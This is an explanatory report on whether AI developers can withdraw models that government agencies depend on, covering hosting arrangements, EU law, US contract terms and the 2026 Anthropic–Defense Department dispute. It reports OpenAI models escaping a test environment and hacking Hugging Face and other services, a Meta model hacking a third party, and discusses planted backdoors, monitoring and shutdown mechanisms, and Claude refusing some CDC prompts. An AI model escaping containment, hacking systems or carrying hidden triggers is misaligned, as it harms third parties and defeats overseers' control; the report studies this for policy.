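# Whether an AI developer can withdraw a model that government systems depend on

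## What it means to withdraw a model from government use

Withdrawing an AI model means ending its use after customers have begun to rely on it. The developer may narrow what the model does, replace it with another version or stop it altogether. This is fairly simple for a consumer chatbot, because the developer controls the service and a change reaches every user. It is harder in government, where a military or intelligence agency may reach the model through another company's software, run it on a network that the developer cannot connect to, and need a new security approval before running a substitute.

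A language model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude is a large file of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and computers with suitable chips can run the model without the developer's help. Most commercial customers never have a copy and instead send requests to servers that the developer or a cloud company runs.

Developers release their models in versions, and two versions under the same product name can behave differently. A customer that has tested one version therefore often sets its system to use only that version. If a version turns out to have a fault, the developer may be able to return to a previous version without it, but a customer whose system is still set to the faulty version does not benefit from a repair until it changes the setting.

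Many agencies get the model only through an integrator, a contractor such as the data-analysis company Palantir that builds the model into a larger system and sells that system to the government. The system's users may see a map or a queue of reports rather than the model itself. Some of these systems run on isolated networks, so the developer cannot reach the model remotely. US government systems also need an authority to operate, a formal approval in which an official accepts the security risk of running the system. Changing the model can require a new approval, so an agency might lack permission to run a repaired model even if the developer delivered it within a day.

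### Restriction, rollback, retirement and recall

Restriction leaves the model running, but the developer blocks certain requests, cuts off certain users or takes away a tool such as web access. Rollback returns users to an earlier version. Retirement, also called deprecation, is a planned end of service with a notice period in which customers can move to something else. Recall is unplanned and happens when the developer finds a fault in a model that customers already have and wants it out of use.

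A retirement and a recall can involve identical technical work, such as deleting the same file from the same server, but they differ in how much time the customer has to prepare. A developer can also combine these steps. It might restrict a model within the hour, roll users back to an earlier version the next day, and recall the faulty version once the older one has proved sound. Rollback may not remove the fault if both versions were trained on the same bad data.

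European law uses two of these words more narrowly. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines the "withdrawal" of an AI system as any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. "Recall" covers measures that aim to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable its use. Only recall therefore applies to a system that an agency has already installed. Both definitions depend on the measure's aim, so a provider that orders a recall has carried one out in the Act's sense even if some copies keep running.

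Article 20 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, if the provider has reason to think that it breaks the Act's requirements. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using the system. High-risk systems include many used in policing, border control and critical infrastructure. Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model, the kind that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell, restrict, withdraw or recall it. The two articles can apply to different companies, because an integrator that sells a system under its own name will usually count as its provider, and so have the Article 20 duties, even though another company trained the model inside it.

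Article 2(3) excludes from the Act AI systems that organisations supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, such as an army's targeting software. A model's civilian uses, such as in a tax office, remain under the Act even when armed forces use the same model. A developer could therefore comply with a Commission request by recalling a model from every civilian customer in Europe while military copies of the same weights kept running.

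### Why a developer might need to withdraw a model

The case for withdrawal rests on the limits of testing before release. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) gives two such limits: assessments may miss some risks, and later improvements, integrations and uses can add new ones. The second matters for government work because integrators connect models to data and tools that the developer may never have tested them with.

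A developer may discover a dangerous capability only after agencies have installed the model. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its model Astra might reach "Critical", a threshold for cyberattack ability in the company's safety rules. *Path to Astra* reports that by September 1 OpenAI had concluded that Astra, with suitable tools and access, could find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing the individual steps. Because OpenAI learned this before release, it could add safeguards first. If the evidence had arrived six months after agencies installed Astra, OpenAI would have faced the question of whether to recall it.

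A hidden backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that stays dormant until a trigger appears, such as a particular phrase or date. Ordinary tests can miss it because they do not contain the trigger. Restricting the model is a weak remedy because nobody knows which requests to block. Going back to an earlier version helps only if that version predates the tampering.

Misaligned behaviour means that a model pursues ends, or uses means, that its developer and users did not intend. In July 2026 several OpenAI models escaped a controlled test environment, where they were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure their hacking ability. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part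 II*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. In early August Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company misconfigured its setup, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. These cases are evidence that the fault is real, but because they arose in testing, they don't show that anyone can remove a faulty model from a customer's network.

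The remaining reason to withdraw a model is serious misuse, which often affects other customers the least. If one user is planning a cyberattack, the developer can close that account. It has to withdraw the whole model only when it cannot tell abusers from legitimate users or cannot fix the weakness they exploit. If the developer thinks the government itself is misusing the model, what it may do depends on the contract.

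### An early plan for pulling deployed models

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gave an early and fairly complete account of how a developer should prepare to restrict or withdraw a model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams were then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They based their approach on incident response in cybersecurity, where organisations assume that some defences will fail and rehearse what to do next. The corrections range from limits on particular users, through caps on how often customers may call the model and blocks on particular features or uses, to complete shutdown. A developer can combine them and need not begin with the harshest.

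The paper divides the work into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery with follow-up. Much of the work happens during preparation, before anything has gone wrong, when the developer sets thresholds for acting, assigns people to act and tells customers what may happen. Two of the paper's recommendations matter especially for government use: developers should keep control over access to their models, and they should agree with downstream businesses and users that corrections are allowed.

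O'Brien and colleagues also discuss why a company might hesitate to shut down a model. Doing so can harm the company, and it raises coordination problems because a developer that acts alone suffers harm its competitors avoid. They limit their plan to models that customers reach through an interface controlled by the developer or another upstream party, which excludes models whose weights anyone can download. A copy of the weights on an isolated government network fits neither category, because neither the public nor the developer can access it.

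### What the developers have promised

By 2026 the three leading American developers had all published safety frameworks, which set out how a company will handle severe risks from its models. All three frameworks cover the decision to release a model at length but give much less detail on withdrawing one.

A 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a commitment, under the heading "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling", to take a model out of deployment and replace it with a less capable one if the company could not otherwise bring the risk down. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July 8, 2026, has no such section, and its nearest commitments concern delay. The company will delay development and deployment as needed if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its relevant competitors can show strong safety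 measures. In other situations it "would strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic also commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and explains whether their benefits justify their risks. The company must therefore regularly make the judgement that would precede a withdrawal, but its chief executive and one senior officer remain free to decide what follows from it.

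Anthropic loosened its earlier commitments, arguing that a developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to less careful rivals. This is a serious argument about whether to build the next model, but it carries less weight for a recall. A company that moves its customers from a faulty version to last year's sound one loses some business and some performance, but it can continue training and research.

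OpenAI has made similar commitments. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, says that the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. After release, its teams investigate incidents and, if necessary, "mitigate and contain" them. Containment could well include withdrawal, but the incident-response section does not explicitly promise it. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* also makes safeguards a condition of deployment, and the company announced in August 2026 that it would revise it.

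Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, states that the company's risk assessments and mitigations "may be updated" in light of monitoring after release, but it does not commit Google to withdrawing a model. It also allows Google to release a powerful model's weights openly if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, and such a release cannot be reversed.

These commitments barely mention government deployments. Anthropic comes closest, remarking that sabotage by misaligned AI may "down the line" become a concern in government and other high-stakes settings, although US defence systems were already using Claude before the Pentagon began removing it in 2026. OpenAI and Google treat governments mainly as bodies to consult or inform. Under one of its criteria, Google considers small and private deployments potentially much less risky than large public ones.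 That makes sense if the worry is misuse by strangers, but it could mislead in a military setting, where a faulty model on a closed network may have few users and still do great harm.

A developer may be able to withdraw a model even if it has not promised to. *Control Room* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a central system that can halt a model's output anywhere in the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. According to *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, monitoring software sends the job's identifier to Control Room, and the next time the job asks the model for output, the serving software checks its permission and refuses. The 35 seconds come from a cache, a short-term store of earlier permissions. If Control Room fails, the serving software refuses all such requests by default. The site also reports OpenAI's statement that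 the service customers use has a more centralised design, and that the company can already take down deployments there.

Those 35 seconds start only after someone has made the decision. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. Restarting took far longer. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools, then reviewed them one by one, and a significant number were still paused in mid-August. OpenAI was stopping its own experiments on infrastructure it controlled, and no outside customer was waiting for the results.

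### Three tests of a withdrawal

For a model inside a government system, a withdrawal works only if it passes three tests:

1. The developer can decide to withdraw the model. It needs to learn of the fault, and it needs the legal right and the practical freedom to act on what it learns.
2. Every running copy stops, including copies on isolated networks and inside integrators' products. The removal time runs from the decision until the last use in the affected systems has ended.
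3. The work the model did can continue or stop safely. That requires a fallback, which may be another approved model, an older version or a manual procedure that staff still know how to carry out.

The same feature can make a model pass one of these tests and fail another. If an agency depends on the developer's servers, the developer can stop the model in minutes, possibly in the middle of an operation for which the agency has no substitute. If the agency keeps its own copy on an isolated network, the developer can't suddenly cut it off, but a faulty model stays in use until someone with access to that network removes it.

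## Who can switch the model off

The people who run a model's computers can switch it off by deleting the weights or shutting down the serving software, which is the program that loads the weights and answers requests. People who control only the connection to the model can close an account or block traffic at a firewall, which cuts off one group of users while the model keeps running for others. A government customer can almost always cut off its own staff in at least one of these ways. Whether the developer can also cut them off depends on who holds the weights and who runs the computers.

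### Six hosting arrangements

The developer has the most control when it runs the model on its own servers. It holds the weights, installs each new version and can see incoming requests, within the privacy terms of the customer's contract. It can block one kind of request, close one account or stop serving a version to everyone. Commercial Claude also has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful as it happens and can sometimes intervene, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued the order in August in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department. Once someone has decided to stop the model, doing it should take seconds or minutes. For comparison, OpenAI's halt on its research infrastructure took 35 seconds.

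Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to other companies' models from their own data centres. The reseller stores the weights, and its staff run the serving software. The developer supplies new versions, the reseller installs them, and customers often choose when to switch to them. Depending on its contract with the reseller, the developer may see only usage totals and reports of abuse. To stop the model, the developer asks the reseller to disable it. This probably takes hours if both companies agree, but a reseller with its own obligations to customers may want reasons first.

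A government cloud region is a group of data centres that a cloud company reserves for government customers and staffs with vetted people. It works much like the commercial version, but fewer outsiders have access and significant changes need government approval. In June 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, and the Defense Department authorised Claude for the highest levels of cloud security below classified work. Those authorisations determine what data a system may handle but don't cover who can turn the model off. In practice, either the cloud company or the agency can turn it off, and the developer has to ask one of them to do so.

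When a partner, such as an integrator or a cloud company, runs the model on an isolated classified network, the developer hands over the weights and has no connection to the machines afterwards. The partner installs a new version only after the government has tested and approved it. Either the partner or the government can shut the model down, possibly within minutes for a single system. A developer that wants the model shut down has to reach people with the right security clearance and persuade them to do it.

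An agency that runs the model on its own hardware doesn't depend on a partner. Its administrators install updates, and the developer sees only what the agency chooses to report. The administrators can stop one server quickly, but the agency may also have copies on backup systems, test machines or equipment in the field, and someone has to find and stop each one.

A developer has the least control over a model whose weights anyone can download. It can take down its own download page, but that doesn't affect existing copies. It may not know which agencies use the model, so it can't be sure of warning them. An agency can still delete its own copies as quickly as it could any other model on its hardware.

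| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who installs updates | What the developer can see | What stops the model | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Developer | Developer | Requests and answers, within the contract's privacy terms | Developer stops serving the version or closes the account | Seconds to minutes |
| Commercial cloud reseller | Cloud company | Cloud company, using versions from the developer | Often only usage totals and abuse reports | Cloud company disables the model | Probably hours |
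| Government cloud region | Cloud company | Cloud company, after government approval | Usually less than in the commercial cloud | Cloud company or agency disables the model | Hours to days |
| Isolated classified network run by a partner | Partner or government | Partner, after government testing | Nothing, in Claude's case | Partner or government shuts the model down | Minutes for one system once they decide, but the developer cannot set a deadline |
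| Customer's own hardware | Agency | Agency or its contractor | Only what the agency reports | Agency stops every copy | Hours at one site, longer for scattered copies |
| Openly downloadable weights | Anyone who wants them | Each user | Download counts at most | Each user deletes its own copy | Never complete worldwide |

Court records support the table's entries on classified networks and show how quickly customers can stop using a model on their own. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. As Judge Lin recounted, the Office of Personnel Management announced that it had blocked Claude, effective immediately, and the General Services Administration told agencies it was suspending Anthropic's models on USAi, its shared AI platform. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the following week. These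 dates come mostly from announcements and internal messages, so they are a more reliable record of when agencies gave the instruction than of when the last employee stopped using the model. The other times in the table are estimates based on who controls the machines.

One model can be in several of these arrangements at once. Anthropic could stop serving a version of Claude from its own servers but still have to ask a cloud company to disable it in a government region. If the fault also affected a model on a classified network, Anthropic would have to ask a partner or the government as well. A developer may therefore complete a recall for the public long before it completes one for the military.

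### Claude on classified networks

The best-documented case of a model its developer cannot access is Claude at the Defense Department, which the court papers call the Department of War. In November 2024, Anthropic partnered with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, to offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies, according to Open's *The Claude War*. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes Anthropic as the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

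From March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov through partners' platforms. Anthropic made this set of models for national-security customers and trained them to work with classified material that the commercial versions might refuse to handle. A year later the military was using Claude mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines and analyses battlefield data, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

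The question of who controlled these copies reached the courts after Anthropic and the Department disagreed about permitted uses and the Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the reasons for the label in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, 2026. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Department had crossed one of its limits. He also warned of hidden back doors and of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Here a back door mainly means a secret way for the company to reach a running model, rather than a planted behaviour that waits for a trigger. At a hearing later that month, a government lawyer repeated the worry that Anthropic would manipulate the software so it no longer worked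 as the Department expected.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April with the federal appeals court in Washington, describes what happens after a partner platform puts Claude into military operation. It draws on sworn statements from senior staff, including the company's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. According to the brief, Anthropic has no continuing access to the model. Its staff cannot log in to a Department system to change or disable it, and there is no back door or remote kill switch. They cannot send the model changes that the Department has not approved. They also cannot directly see how the Department uses the model, or operate or read the monitoring tools that run alongside it. The company says it can influence its models for the Department "only prior to operational deployment".

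The statements fit the way language models work. Running a model does not change its weights, so the copy keeps the same weights for as long as it is used. Companies can often repair conventional software with a patch that changes part of the program, but Anthropic has to train a new Claude model to replace the old one entirely. Before the replacement, cloud providers and the Department test the new model's security and its answers to prompts that resemble real tasks. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations, although it responds to the Department's feedback and requests. The partner or the Department can still alter what a fixed model does by changing its instructions, or the documents and tools available to it, but Anthropic does not control these changes.

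The government soon changed its argument. In a declaration on March 17, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In another declaration a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the time both sides asked Judge Lin to decide the case without a trial, government lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the Department's true concern. They argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" version in future. In July MLex, a regulatory news service, reported Anthropic's reply in the Washington case. Anthropic argued that the label had rested on fears about access after deployment, and that if the Department had known all along that Anthropic had no such access, its decision was even more arbitrary.

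Judge Lin treated the main technical facts as undisputed. Anthropic's role in putting models on the Department's systems ends when it gives the model to the Department or a main contractor. The deployed model doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The judge also found nothing in the government's record that explained how a back door would work.

These statements by Anthropic employees are strong evidence, though weaker than an independent inspection would be, because Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that it could not interfere. But the government controlled the networks and had a strong reason to disprove the statements. It had an audit for malicious or unintended intrusions involving Anthropic's technology, and it did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing. The statements describe Anthropic's arrangements in early 2026,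 so they may not hold for OpenAI's or Google's models, or for Anthropic's own under a different contract.

In the Washington case, Michael's further declaration on how Anthropic could affect its models after delivery mentioned Anthropic engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that such engineers could reach a deployed model only if the Department let them in, and would then work under its supervision. The company therefore has no access of its own, but some of its staff might have access with the customer's permission. These engineers could help the Department remove a faulty model, but could not remove it against the Department's wishes.

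In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit paid more attention to what Anthropic does before delivery. The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports the majority's view that the Department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design". Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, according to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026).

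Such a restriction affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude it was using refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

The two courts' accounts of the technology are compatible, because one concerns the period after delivery and the other the period before it. A developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks, and the model will still refuse them on an isolated network. But the developer has to choose those tasks before delivery. If Anthropic discovered next year that Claude Gov misjudged a particular kind of intelligence report, it could not add a refusal to the copy already in use.

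### Monitoring that the developer cannot read

Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that records a risk score for each prompt. According to Judge Lin, Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the tool cannot intervene or affect the model's behaviour. A high score does not block the prompt or alert Anthropic.

This makes it harder for the developer to learn of a fault. If military users received dangerously wrong answers, the evidence would be on the Department's side of the network. Anthropic would have to learn about the fault from the Department's feedback, its own tests of the same model, or a similar fault in a commercial version. The last two are imperfect substitutes for feedback because Claude Gov differs from commercial Claude, and Anthropic's testers may not know enough about classified work to reproduce the conditions in which a fault appears.

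Even if Anthropic could read the scores, they would help more with misuse than with some of the other reasons for a recall, because they rate the user's prompts. A prompt that triggers a planted backdoor might look harmless, and a misaligned model might act badly after an ordinary request. A monitoring system to support recalls would also need to examine the model's answers and the actions it takes through other software.

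The usage policy, the part of the agreement that lists forbidden uses, prohibited the Defense Department from using the model for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see directly whether users complied, so the policy does not make up for the missing data. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of these limits. Anthropic has denied that it wanted an approval role in operations, and refusing an exception would not have switched the model off in any case.

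Anthropic is known to have questioned a particular military operation only once, when an executive raised the matter with a software vendor that worked for the Department. Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop the use, and Amodei later confirmed to the Department that the company had no objection to it. This suggests that the company learned about military uses through conversations with partners, a slow and uncertain way to discover a fault.

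### What power the developer keeps

Anthropic cannot stop a Claude Gov model that is already in use, but it decides whether to offer the Department another one. A developer in this position can end its support or refuse to supply new versions. It can also warn the customer about a fault and ask them to shut the model down. How effective these options are depends on why the developer is withdrawing the model.

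A developer can put pressure on a customer that wants better models by refusing to supply new versions. Updates mattered in the government's own case: after it gave up its claim about remote access, its remaining technical worry was what Anthropic might put into the next version. But the Department also has power over updates, because it decides whether and when to install any model Anthropic chooses to offer. A developer therefore cannot use an update to remove a faulty model unless the customer accepts the update.

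The pressure also builds slowly. The customer loses nothing on the day of the refusal, because its existing model still works as well as before. It is worse off once other models do the same job noticeably better, and by then it may have found another supplier. The Pentagon had alternatives, because in July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Open. If the customer changes supplier, the old model eventually goes out of use, but the customer decides when.

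Withholding new versions gives a developer leverage in a dispute over how the customer uses the model, but it does not suit a recall. Anthropic repairs a Claude model by training a new one, so withholding new versions would also withhold the repair. A developer that has found a serious fault usually wants the customer to test and install a replacement as quickly as possible.

Ending support has a similar drawback. Without the developer's staff to answer technical questions, respond to test results and help connect the model to other software, the partner has to solve problems by itself, but the model can keep answering prompts. Losing the staff's help could even delay the model's removal, because the staff know how it behaves and can help the customer compare it with a substitute. Both Anthropic and the Department wanted that help to continue during a transition. Amodei repeatedly offered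 to help the Department move to another supplier, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered Anthropic to continue its services for up to six months.

The developer's remaining option is to warn the customer and ask it to act. This is its most useful power in an emergency and also its least coercive. The warning has to identify the affected version, describe the fault and give the customer some way to check it. It also has to reach someone who can stop the model, who may work for the integrator, the cloud provider or the Department. A developer that supplies its model through partners may not know every system they have put it in, so it may have to rely on them to pass the warning on.

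A customer will often have good reason to listen to a developer's warning about its model. A department that feared hidden back doors in Claude would presumably take a warning about a planted backdoor seriously. Its response to a less certain warning, such as one that the model has behaved deceptively in a few laboratory tests, is harder to predict. Officials would have to weigh a possible fault against the certain loss of a tool already in use. If they were already in a dispute with the developer, they might also suspect it of using the warning to gain control over operations. In 2026 the Department treated Anthropic's contract terms as a demand for an "operational veto", which suggests that officials could suspect this even when the fault was real.

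Shutting off access can be quick once the customer agrees, as the civilian agencies showed in February and March, but the Defense Department gave its own components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The civilian agencies could block a service and let their staff work without it, whereas the military had built Claude into systems it wanted to keep using. The longer deadline therefore does not prove that a classified model is technically hard to stop.

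### Why an ageing model is not a withdrawn one

If the developer refuses to supply updates and the customer keeps the old model, the model becomes outdated but keeps working. Suppose an agency installed a version in January and the developer found a planted backdoor in it in March. The developer stops supplying new versions, and the agency does nothing. The following January, the weights are identical, so the model can do the same tasks about as well as before, and the backdoor still responds to the same trigger.

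The world around the model has changed. The model has no information about the past year unless someone supplies it with each request. Competing models have improved, and software connected to the old one may have changed in ways that cause errors. Attackers have had another year to find the trigger or new ways to manipulate the model. Users may rely on it less because it seems dated, or more because they have built more of their work around it. The same fault can therefore pose a greater danger to the agency than it did a year ago.

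A model that ages without being withdrawn has no set end date. An agency might keep it for years if it does one narrow job well enough, such as sorting incoming reports, and nobody has a reason to pay for a change. Approval rules can also help keep an old model in use, because even a faulty version that already has authority to operate can keep running until an official revokes that authority or lets it lapse.

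When a developer stops supporting a model for commercial reasons, keeping the ageing model can be better than losing it. If Anthropic wanted to stop maintaining an old version, a customer could keep using a sound copy while preparing a replacement, with no sudden interruption. But if the model had a dangerous fault, the customer's ability to keep running it would be a safety risk.

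## Who has the legal right to stop the service

Under an ordinary US federal contract, the government can end the service whenever it likes, but the supplier cannot. A developer that runs a model on its own servers may be able to stop it within minutes, but doing so against the agency's wishes would probably break the contract. A developer whose model runs on an isolated network cannot shut it off itself. Its contract still affects whether it may refuse to provide support and new versions, and what consequences it could face for refusing.

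### The standard contract terms

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), and its clause 52.212-4 sets the usual terms for commercial products and services. Paragraph (l) allows the government to terminate all or part of a contract "for its sole convenience", even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. The agency must then pay for the share of the work already done and for reasonable costs that the supplier can show resulted from the termination, but not for the profit the supplier expected from the remaining work. The supplier has no matching right to end the contract if it becomes inconvenient or if the supplier comes to believe its product is unsafe.

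Paragraph (d) requires the supplier to "proceed diligently" with its work while a dispute under the contract continues. Clause 52.233-1, which governs those disputes, adds a duty to comply with the decisions of the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the agency. A developer that thinks an agency is breaking the developer's usage limits submits a claim to that officer. If the officer rejects it, the developer can appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Either route can take years, and the developer has to keep the model running in the meantime. Courts have excused contractors from this duty in narrow cases, such as a serious breach by the government, but a contractor that stops work because it wrongly believes it is excused is in default.

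If a fault is discovered and the agency agrees that the version is dangerous, the agency and the developer can change the contract in writing the same day. The developer's duty to continue the service matters when the agency doubts the fault, or accepts that it exists but prefers a faulty model to none.

The General Services Administration (GSA) has a stricter rule for its own contracts. Software companies' standard licence terms often let them suspend a customer who breaks those terms, but GSA's acquisition regulation overrides such provisions. The supplier may not revoke, terminate or suspend the government's rights on its own initiative unless the contract allows it. If it believes an agency has broken the licence, it must pursue a claim while it continues to perform. GSA also buys for other agencies, so the rule can apply far beyond its own offices. In August 2025, GSA announced an agreement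 with Anthropic to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

The government has been rewriting the FAR since 2025, and agencies have adopted much of the new text through temporary deviations, so clause numbers and paragraph letters may differ between contracts. The version written into a contract binds both sides.

### Other transactions and integrators

The Defense Department can also buy technology through an "other transaction", an agreement that Congress lets it make outside most procurement rules, often to develop a prototype. Neither the FAR clauses nor the statute behind the claims process applies automatically, so the two sides negotiate their own terms on termination, disputes and licences. A developer could ask for the right to suspend a version after finding a grave fault, and the Department could agree, refuse or ask for a promise not to suspend it. Anthropic's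 July 2025 agreement with the Department was a prototype other transaction.

A developer that sells through an integrator may have no contract with the user. The Department signs a contract with a prime contractor such as Palantir, which signs another with the developer. This was the arrangement in the dispute over Claude. In his March memorandum, Michael referred to the terms of Anthropic's contract with "our Prime contractor", and the Department's platform partners, rather than the Department itself, had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy.

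If the developer stops supplying the integrator, the integrator still owes the government a working system. It may have to find another model quickly or default on its own contract, and it can then seek damages from the developer. Integrators try to avoid this by copying the government's terms into their subcontracts, including the duty to keep working during a dispute. A developer that objects to how the Department uses its model has to raise this with the integrator, because a subcontractor normally cannot bring a claim against the government in its own name.

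The lack of a direct contract between the government and the developer limits the government much less than it limits the developer. The supply-chain law that the government used against Anthropic lets an agency bar its contractors from using a particular subcontractor on the agency's work. The State Department also acted through its contractors after President Trump's order of February 27. In internal messages quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub".

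### How the terms changed in 2026

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Department contract for AI services.

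The provision makes permitted uses depend on the law instead of the supplier's policy. This conflicts with restriction, the mildest form of withdrawal. Suppose a developer learns that its model often mistakes civilian lorries for military ones in satellite pictures and wants to bar that use until it has trained a replacement. If the use is lawful, the contract allows it, and the developer can only advise against it. The provision does not stop the developer from reporting the fault, and permission to use a model for any lawful purpose does not guarantee that the model will do the job well.

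Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or the Department might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and perform them ahead of other work. Hegseth warned that the Act could compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions.

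The Department never carried out that threat, so no court had to decide whether the Act allows it. Requiring a company to fill an order for its existing product is a familiar use of the law, but making it rewrite its licence terms or train a different model would go much further. If a government established that broader power, it could also order a developer to keep serving a version the developer wanted to retire, although the order would not repair the fault.

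After Anthropic refused, the government ended the relationship but still demanded up to six more months of service. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. In an emergency motion in March, Anthropic said the demand for continued service contradicted the ban on other contractors using its products.

GSA has written a separate AI clause for civilian purchases. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still objected to a revised draft in August, partly because it might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA then issued the clause as a deviation ahead of formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it immediately (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026)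 gave October 19 as the effective date and reported that GSA had made some of the changes industry groups wanted.

The effect of a recall depends mainly on the agency's licence. If the supplier cannot revoke the licence during the contract, the agency may lawfully keep using a version that the developer has asked it to stop using. If the licence is tied to a named version, the developer may also need the agency's consent to deliver a repaired one.

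### Two courts on Anthropic's exclusion

The Department excluded Anthropic under two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the military's national-security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies across federal procurement. As the law firm Jones Walker explained, Anthropic could challenge the section 3252 label in an ordinary civil suit, but had to take its section 4713 challenge straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. The civil suit went to Judge Lin in California.

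Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and she concluded that Anthropic did not fit that definition. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. Officials' own actions also weakened the government's case. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security.

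Judge Lin wrote that the Department was free to choose its AI vendor, and her earlier injunction had expressly allowed it to move to other companies. An article in Lawfare similarly argued that the government needs no extraordinary powers to drop a vendor. Judge Lin gave Anthropic neither a right to remain a supplier nor any power over models already in use, so even a complete victory in her court would leave the ordinary contract terms in place.

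The U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Department on September 25, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas that Judge Neomi Rao joined. Section 4713's definition is wider than section 3252's and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its use. The majority decided that this did not require a bad motive. It took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

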